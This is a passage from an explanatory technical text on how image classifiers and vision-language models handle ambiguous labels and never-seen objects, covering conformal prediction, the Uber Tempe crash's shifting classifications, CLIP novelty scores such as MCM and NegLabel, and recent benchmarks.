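Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, propose adding blurred, rotated or otherwise altered copies of the calibration images. Several copies of one photograph are not exchangeable with a single new photograph, so they also make altered copies of the new image. For each class, they calculate how unusual each copy's score would be among the calibration scores, then average the results over the copies. The proven coverage falls from 1 − α to 1 − 2α, or from 90% to 80% when α = 0.1. The proof still assumes that the new photograph, before alteration, comes from the same source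 as the calibration photographs, so the guarantee does not cover new conditions such as real fog.

No threshold can help with new classes, because a set drawn from dog, wolf and horse cannot contain "coyote". If 10% of the images in use show new classes and coverage is 90% on the rest, overall coverage is 0.9 × 90% = 81%. Screening images with a novelty detector recovers part of the loss. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images show new classes. A detector might accept 95% of the known images and 33% of the new ones, which is about the best result on SSB-hard in the earlier table. It would then accept 855 known images and 33 new ones. If coverage is 90% on those known images, it is about 87% on all accepted images. The developer must first put the calibration images through the same detector, since the known images it accepts may be easier than average.

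Calibration labels can be ambiguous. Suppose the 99 calibration images are like the earlier photographs of animals in fog, with 60% of votes for dog and 40% for wolf. These shares match how often each animal is really there, and the network gives the same probabilities. If the developer keeps only the majority label, every image counts as a dog and has a score of 0.4. The threshold is then 0.4, and every new image gets the set "dog". This set always contains the majority label but contains the real animal only 60% of the time.

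Stutz and colleagues found the same problem in a classifier of skin conditions, about which dermatologists often disagree. They calibrated the prediction sets on majority labels for 72% coverage, but the sets' coverage of the experts' opinions was about ten percentage points below that target on average.

Their repair, Monte Carlo conformal prediction, draws each calibration label at random according to the experts' opinions. In the fog example, about 59 images get the label "dog", with a score of 0.4, and about 40 get "wolf", with a score of 0.6. The 90th smallest score is now 0.6, so the set becomes "dog or wolf". The repair closed the gap on the skin conditions.

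One draw per image keeps the coverage guarantee at 1 − α, but the threshold depends heavily on the random draws. Several draws per image make the threshold steadier but lower the guarantee to 1 − 2α, although measured coverage stayed close to 1 − α. Setting aside some calibration images to correct for the averaging brings the guarantee back to almost 1 − α.

The guarantee applies to the experts' combined opinion, not the patient's actual condition, which doctors often can't establish without invasive tests. If all the dermatologists overlook a rare disease, the sets may omit it too. *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2024) describes a related method that covers the whole list of vote shares instead of a single label. For the husky, it would give a range of possible splits of the vote between dog and wolf.

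### When the answer keeps changing

A self-driving vehicle must act on a stream of its classifier's answers and can't wait for a person to check each doubtful object. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), records how the system classified her and what path it predicted for her.

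| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between along the next lane and not moving |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the vehicle's path |
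| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the vehicle's path |

The system combined lasers, radar and cameras, so this was not a failure of an image classifier alone. The system had a "pedestrian" class but never assigned it to her. A person walking beside a bicycle, away from any crosswalk, is arguably an unfamiliar example of a known class.

The changes of label did more harm than any single label. The system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane, but it discarded those positions whenever the class changed. It also treated every "other" object as standing still. The sensors tracked the woman as she crossed the road, but each time her label changed, the system lost the evidence that she was moving sideways. According to the NTSB, the system could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, but only from the speed it observed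 while it continuously classified the person as a pedestrian.

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the vehicle could no longer steer around the woman. The system then suppressed braking for one second, a delay the company had introduced because false alarms might cause needless violent manoeuvres. The vehicle hit her at 39 miles per hour.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone. It listed the company's poor safety culture, weak state oversight and the woman's crossing outside a crosswalk as contributing factors. Better classification was therefore only one of several things that could have prevented the death.

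Afterwards, the company changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, and to treat crossing the road outside a crosswalk as a possible goal. In the company's simulation of the crash, the new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. The simulation doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the positions, because the new version also classified her correctly and no longer delayed braking.

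A planner can keep a belief (a probability for each possible state of the world) and update it with every observation, so that it doesn't depend on one label at a time. *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (Schäfers, Krale and colleagues, 2026) does this with an image classifier. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a model for choosing actions when the true state is hidden. The planner adjusts its belief for how it expects the world to have changed, then combines it with the classifier's probabilities for all classes, not just the top one.

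Suppose a car approaches a traffic light that is equally likely to be red or green and doesn't change. The classifier gives red a probability of 0.6 in each of three consecutive images. If its errors on these images are unrelated, the combined probability of red rises from 0.5 to 0.60, then 0.69, then 0.77. A planner that received only the label "red" three times could not distinguish this weak evidence from three near-certain classifications. But if fog affects all three images, the errors are related, and 0.77 is too high.

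To limit such mistakes, Schäfers and colleagues either discard predictions with high uncertainty or give them less influence on the planner's belief. Both methods keep what the planner learned from earlier images, which Uber's system threw away each time it changed an object's class. Their framework did better than learning to act directly from the images, and using the uncertainty made it more robust to visual corruption. They tested it on problems with few states and actions, which are far simpler than driving on a city street.

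If the system in Tempe had split its probability between vehicle, bicycle and pedestrian, it would have kept open the possibility that the object was crossing the road. If hitting a person is 1,000 times as bad as slowing down, and slowing down prevents the collision, then slowing down is worthwhile whenever the chance of a collision is above 0.1%. With a threshold that low, the probabilities need to be accurate, because a system that overestimates small risks would brake constantly.

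The belief also covers only the states that the designers listed. Schäfers and colleagues use uncertainty measures that include the top softmax probability and entropy, so a confident label for a never-seen object would get nearly full weight in the belief. Adding a state such as "unknown moving object" would let a planner keep following an unidentified object, provided the classifier, or a separate novelty score such as ignorance, gives that state enough probability.

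## Vision-language models without a fixed list of classes

The user of a vision-language model can change its classes by typing different words. Adding "coyote" to a list of dog, wolf and horse takes a few seconds and requires no photographs. But images can still show objects that are missing from the list, and the model may not recognise everything that is on it.

### Classifying with words

CLIP uses two networks to match images with captions. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns text into a list of the same length. Training raised the cosine similarity between each image and its own caption, and lowered it between that image and other images' captions. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with phrases supplied by the user, one for each class, and picks the most similar.

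For a vision-language model, "never seen" can mean two things. The object's class may be missing from the user's list but present in the training data. CLIP, for example, has almost certainly trained on captioned photographs of coyotes, so it probably has the information it needs to reject a coyote image when "coyote" isn't on the list. Or the object may be missing from the training data, like a gadget that went on sale after training, in which case adding its name to the list doesn't help.

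Most detection methods for CLIP address the first case. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) defines a new class as one missing from the user's list, regardless of what the pretraining data contained. By that definition, a test remains valid even if CLIP was trained on thousands of pictures of the "new" objects.

### MCM

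Ming and colleagues proposed maximum concept matching (MCM), which applies softmax to the similarities and takes the largest result:

MCM = largest value of exp(s_k / τ) / sum of exp(s_j / τ) over all listed classes

Here s_k is the image's similarity to the phrase for class k, and τ is a temperature, usually set to 1. A low score suggests a new object. The method needs only the class names.

Softmax ignores the overall level of its inputs. This can hide novelty in an ordinary classifier, but it helps with CLIP, because a new object tends to be about equally similar to every listed phrase, while a known object is more similar to one of them than to the rest. Suppose a badly lit dog has similarities of 0.25, 0.19 and 0.17 to dog, wolf and horse, and an aeroplane, which is not listed, has 0.26, 0.25 and 0.25. Judged by the largest similarity, the aeroplane looks more familiar. MCM gives 0.349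 for the dog and 0.336 for the aeroplane, so it correctly ranks the dog as more familiar, though by a small margin.

With ImageNet's thousand classes as the list, MCM's FPR at 95 (the share of new images accepted) averaged 42.7% over collections of plants, scenes and textures. Using the largest similarity without softmax as the score gave an average of 69.1%. The task is much easier with a narrow list, and MCM accepted only 0.08% of images from the same collections when the listed classes were car models.

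Labelled photographs are still useful. On a larger version of CLIP, training one extra layer on ImageNet raised accuracy from 73.3% to 84.1%. The trained layer's energy score had an FPR at 95 of 29.4%, compared with 38.2% for MCM without training. The layer's largest softmax probability did worse than both, at 53.7%.

### Negative labels

MCM compares an image only with the listed classes, so it has no direct evidence that the image shows something else. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, add 10,000 words for other things, called negative labels. Their method, NegLabel, computes the listed classes' share of the total:

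NegLabel = sum over listed classes of exp(s / τ) / sum over listed classes and negative labels of exp(s / τ)

They set τ to 0.01 because CLIP's similarities differ little, typically about 0.3 for a matching image and text and 0.1 for a mismatched pair. The table uses invented similarities, one negative label ("airliner"), and a τ of 0.01 for both scores.

| Image | Similarity to dog, wolf, horse | Similarity to "airliner" | MCM | NegLabel |
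|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear dog | 0.30, 0.24, 0.20 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Husky | 0.29, 0.29, 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Aeroplane | 0.18, 0.17, 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| Coyote | 0.26, 0.28, 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

MCM scores the husky as more novel than the aeroplane because the husky's probability is split between dog and wolf. NegLabel adds the two probabilities together, so doubt about which listed class is right doesn't count as novelty. Jiang and colleagues say this is why NegLabel was much more robust than MCM when they tested known classes in changed styles.

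Neither score rejects the coyote. A negative label "coyote" with a similarity of 0.31 would lower its NegLabel score to 0.05, but the method probably wouldn't choose that word because it is too close to "dog" and "wolf". NegLabel takes nouns and adjectives from WordNet, a large dictionary database, and keeps the ones most distant from the listed classes.

The method needs many negative labels because each one is weak evidence. Suppose a negative label matches a known image 1% of the time and a new image 2% of the time, independently of the others. With 100 labels, the expected numbers of matches are one and two, so a known image can easily get more matches than a new one by chance. With 10,000 labels, they are 100 and 200, with standard deviations of only 10 and 14. Real labels are not independent, however, because their meanings overlap, and a longer list has to include words closer to the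 known classes. In the ImageNet test, FPR at 95 fell from 36.1% with 1,000 words to 25.4% with 10,000, then rose to 31.7% with 50,000.

Negative labels can also make the system reject known objects. Ansari, Wang and Xiong (2025), in *NegRefine*, give three examples from ImageNet:

| Correct class | Similarity | Negative label | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daisy | 0.319 | Blue-eyed African daisy | 0.348 |
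| Beach | 0.275 | Costa Rica | 0.315 |
| Bee (on a flower) | 0.302 | Tickseed sunflower | 0.319 |

The first negative label is a kind of daisy, so it should not have been on the list. The second is a place that CLIP may associate with beaches. Both labels are right for the third picture, which shows a bee and a flower.

NegRefine uses a language model to remove proper nouns and subcategories of the listed classes. For pictures that match several labels, it also tests phrases that combine them. For one picture, "bee and tickseed sunflower" has a similarity of 0.344, compared with 0.319 for the flower alone, which suggests that the picture does contain a bee. If it showed only the flower, adding "bee" should not raise the similarity.

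Ansari and colleagues avoided some of the usual test collections because manual checks had found ImageNet classes in 59.5% of sampled Places images and about a quarter of those from two other collections. The FPR at 95 on three cleaner collections was as follows.

| New images | MCM | NegLabel | NegRefine |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 32.2% | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| OpenImage-O, varied photographs | 41.0% | 28.6% | 23.9% |
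| NINCO | 79.3% | 68.7% | 62.0% |

Negative labels nearly solve the problem for plants but not for NINCO. In the tests described earlier, EVA02-L, a larger network trained on ImageNet, accepted only 16.9% of the NINCO images when used with its best-performing score. The networks differ too much for a fair comparison, but class names alone may not be enough for a developer who has labelled photographs.

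InterNeg, a successor to NegLabel, chooses negative labels by comparing words with images. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts*, point out that CLIP's training compares images with texts, whereas NegLabel selects words by comparing texts with texts. For each known class, InterNeg averages the features of 16 images and measures how far the class name is from that average. It keeps a word only if, for every class, the word is farther from the average than the class name is.

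InterNeg also learns while in use. When an image looks clearly new, the method searches for an artificial "text" that matches the image and adds this text to the negative labels. This step accounts for most of the improvement on the usual four collections, where better word selection alone lowered FPR at 95 from 25.4% to 24.1% and adding the artificial texts lowered it to 14.0%. Xu and colleagues' description of the method as requiring no training on any data is true only of CLIP's weights, since the method needs sample images of every class and a stream that contains new objects.

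InterNeg reached an AUROC of 0.822 on new classes that resemble ImageNet's, compared with 0.752 for NegLabel, but its FPR at 95 was still 65.4%. ΔEnergy and T-QPM, the CLIP methods described earlier, also depend on similarities to a list, so coyotes are likely to be hard for them too.

### Concepts the model itself does not know

*What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies the second meaning of "never seen". Its test, OODConceptBench, dates from October 2026 and contains 560 concepts in seven categories. The categories include things that change over time, fictional things, concepts from cultures that training data may neglect, fine textures, and pictures containing text that contradicts what they show. The full set has 30,752 images from web searches and image generators, and a harder subset has 14,285.

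A model counts as recognising a concept if the similarity between the image and the concept's phrase exceeds a threshold. Each model has its own threshold because similarities are generally higher in some models than in others. To set it, the researchers recorded the highest similarity of each of 2,000 ordinary images, such as digits and pets, to any of the test phrases. The threshold is the 1,901st smallest of these values, which is the same rank rule as in conformal prediction. At most about 5% of similar ordinary images should therefore exceed the threshold for at least one test phrase.

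Across 37 models, recognition ranged from 1.3% to 79.8% on the full set and from 0.5% to 59.6% on the harder set. The lowest scores are misleading because they come from a model trained at the smallest scale in its family. Without that model and the next weakest, the lowest score on the full set was 53.0%. On the harder set, the 37 models averaged 24.6% for fine textures and 68.9% for fictional things.

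Newer models did not always do better. On the harder set, the average was 22.8% for models released in 2021, 48.4% for 2022, 41.1% for 2023, 51.4% for 2024 and 52.4% for 2025.

The image selection exaggerates the early part of this rise. The researchers built the harder set with one of the original CLIP models from 2021, keeping only images whose similarity to their concept was below 0.303. That model's recognition threshold is 0.295, so it can recognise only the images that score between 0.295 and 0.303. Its score fell from 60.5% on the full set to 15.0% on the harder one. All five models in the 2021 group are versions of the original CLIP and probably share many of its weaknesses. On the full set, the rise from 2021 to 2025 was much smaller, from 61.6% to 72.5%.

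Selecting for low similarity may also have collected search errors. The researchers removed unusable files by hand but left ordinary search errors to the automatic filters. A search result that doesn't show the concept should have a low similarity to it, so it would tend to end up in the harder set, where a model would be right not to recognise the concept.

The threshold test considers only a picture's similarity to the phrase for its assigned concept, so its result can differ from CLIP's classification. Suppose a model's threshold is 0.295 and a picture has a similarity of 0.28 to the correct phrase and at most 0.15 to every other. CLIP would classify the picture correctly from any list containing that phrase, but the test would count it as a failure. A picture can also pass the test while matching a different concept better than its assigned one.

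All 37 models compare images with texts and don't answer questions, so the results are only indirect evidence about conversational models. Many conversational models contain the same type of image encoder, so a concept that the encoder misses may be hard for them too. But they process the encoder's features with a language model, which may use details that a single similarity score doesn't reflect.

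### Common objects that models overlook

*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests ten models that answer in words, including GPT-4o and Gemini. Its images show common objects, in everyday photographs and street scenes, that either have an unusual form or play little part in the scene. The researchers describe this as covariate shift, although elsewhere they call the same images semantically out-of-distribution. The test mixes two difficulties, since a crushed car is a known class in an unfamiliar form, while a normal cup at the edge of a street scene is simply easy to miss.

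Two image-text models, CLIP and BLIP-2, selected the objects. An object counted as difficult if a model gave it a low score or ranked another class above it. The tested models then answered two yes-or-no questions, whether the image contained the object and whether it did not, so guessing would be right half the time.

GPT-4o was right 92.0% of the time on ordinary cases, 73.4% on objects that were difficult for one of the two selecting models, and 65.1% on objects that were difficult for both. For most of the other models, accuracy fell by 20 to 30 percentage points from the first group to the last. Some of them use CLIP as their image encoder, so objects chosen for CLIP's low scores may be especially hard for them. However, using different selecting models changed the results by about two points or less.

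Asking the models to reason step by step had mixed effects. On the hardest group, it raised Gemini's accuracy from 63.5% to 73.5% and InternVL2's from 59.1% to 69.3%. GPT-4o got worse, even on ordinary cases, where its accuracy fell from 92.0% to 78.1%.

### Letting a model answer "unknown"

A conversational model can decline in plain language to classify an image, but the prompt may need to allow this. *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?* (Wang and Nalisnick, 2025) tested six models on sorting images into the ten CIFAR-10 classes. In some runs, the prompt also told the models to answer "unknown" if the image was ambiguous.

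One test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs with increasing amounts of noise. Without the instruction, accuracy fell as the noise grew. Llama 3.2 labelled a very noisy picture of a cat as a dog, and another model answered "person", which was not on the list. GPT-4o mini and the largest Qwen model answered that none of the classes applied. With the instruction, all the models answered "unknown" for this image. Across the test, they declined to label more images as the noise increased and were much more accurate on those they did label.

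Two further tests included out-of-place images, which belonged to none of the classes. The first contained 1,800 pictures of CIFAR-10 classes and 1,200 of other objects, all from ImageNet. The second contained 1,000 heart recordings (ECGs), half normal and half abnormal, and 500 pictures of random lines. In the table, recall is the share of out-of-place images that the model refused, and precision is the share of its refusals that were out-of-place images.

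| Model | Objects: precision | Objects: recall | ECG: precision | ECG: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.991 | 0.718 | 0.698 | 0.308 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.964 | 0.757 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.982 | 0.967 | 0.907 | 0.972 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.976 | 0.986 | 0.398 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.964 | 0.974 | 0.360 | 1.000 |

For everyday objects, one added sentence produced a good detector. The ECG results look much worse for two of the strongest models. GPT-4o mini refused all 500 pictures of random lines, but it also refused about 890 of the 1,000 genuine recordings, for a precision of 0.360.

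Some of those refusals may reflect the model's inability to read ECGs. Wang and Nalisnick instructed the model to answer "unknown" if the picture didn't look like an ECG or if it could not classify the recording. A model that can't read ECGs should therefore refuse them, but the scoring counts this as an error. The answer "unknown" also doesn't distinguish novel inputs from ambiguous ones. A prompt could ask for every plausible class instead, but Wang and Nalisnick only let the model choose one class or refuse.

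Allowing the models to refuse to answer hardly helped with galaxies. The researchers used 5,000 pictures that volunteers had sorted by shape, with a record of how much the volunteers agreed on each. The models were less accurate on pictures with less agreement, but they did not refuse these often enough to make up for it. They had probably learned too little about galaxies to detect that a faint spiral arm was open to dispute.

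To predict when a model will refuse, Wang and Nalisnick asked it to describe each image 20 times, with some randomness in the choice of words. A separate language model turned the captions into lists of numbers, which gives

caption diversity = 1 − average cosine similarity between pairs of captions

Three captions with pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 have a diversity of 0.2. For the noisy photographs, diversity rose with the noise and was higher for images the model refused than for those it labelled. A developer can therefore use diversity to check, without correct labels, whether a model is likely to refuse difficult images of a particular kind.

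Caption diversity on the galaxy images stayed flat however much the volunteers disagreed. This correctly predicted that refusal would fail there, but it also shows that consistent captions don't mean an image is clear. A model can describe a disputed galaxy the same way 20 times because it misses the feature in dispute. Captions of a clear image might also vary because it contains many things to mention, as a photo of a crowded desk does.

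The newest model in this study dates from February 2025, and OODBench also tested older models such as GPT-4o. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to models released in 2026, which may refuse more sensibly even without the added sentence.

### Pictures with two readings

The duck-rabbit is a drawing of a head that people can see as a duck facing one way or a rabbit facing the other. Both readings are right, so the best answer names both. This differs from the husky in fog, which has one true class that a sharper picture would reveal.

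With CLIP, the user's list of labels can exclude one reading of an ambiguous image. Suppose a drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit has similarities of 0.28 to "duck", 0.27 to "rabbit" and 0.18 to "horse". If the list contains only "duck" and "horse", softmax with a temperature τ of 0.01 gives "duck" a probability above 0.999. Adding "rabbit" lowers this to 0.73. If the user writes "bunny" instead of "rabbit" and its similarity is 0.29, the probability of "duck" for the same drawing falls to 0.27, and CLIP picks "bunny".

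Experiments suggest that wording affects how vision-language models interpret ambiguous images. In *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images*, Panagopoulou, Melkin and Callison-Burch (2024) collected 29 pictures that can each be seen in two ways and tested twelve models on them. Most of the models strongly preferred one reading, often not the one that people see first. Changing the pictures' brightness or tint barely affected this preference, and rotating them changed it only occasionally. Rewording the question or replacing a label with a synonym had a larger effect.

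A user who asks "What kind of duck is this?" may therefore get a confident answer that never mentions the rabbit. Asking for every plausible reading is safer, but a good answer about the duck-rabbit is weak evidence that a model can find two readings in an unfamiliar picture, because the drawing is famous and the model may have learned both names from captions.
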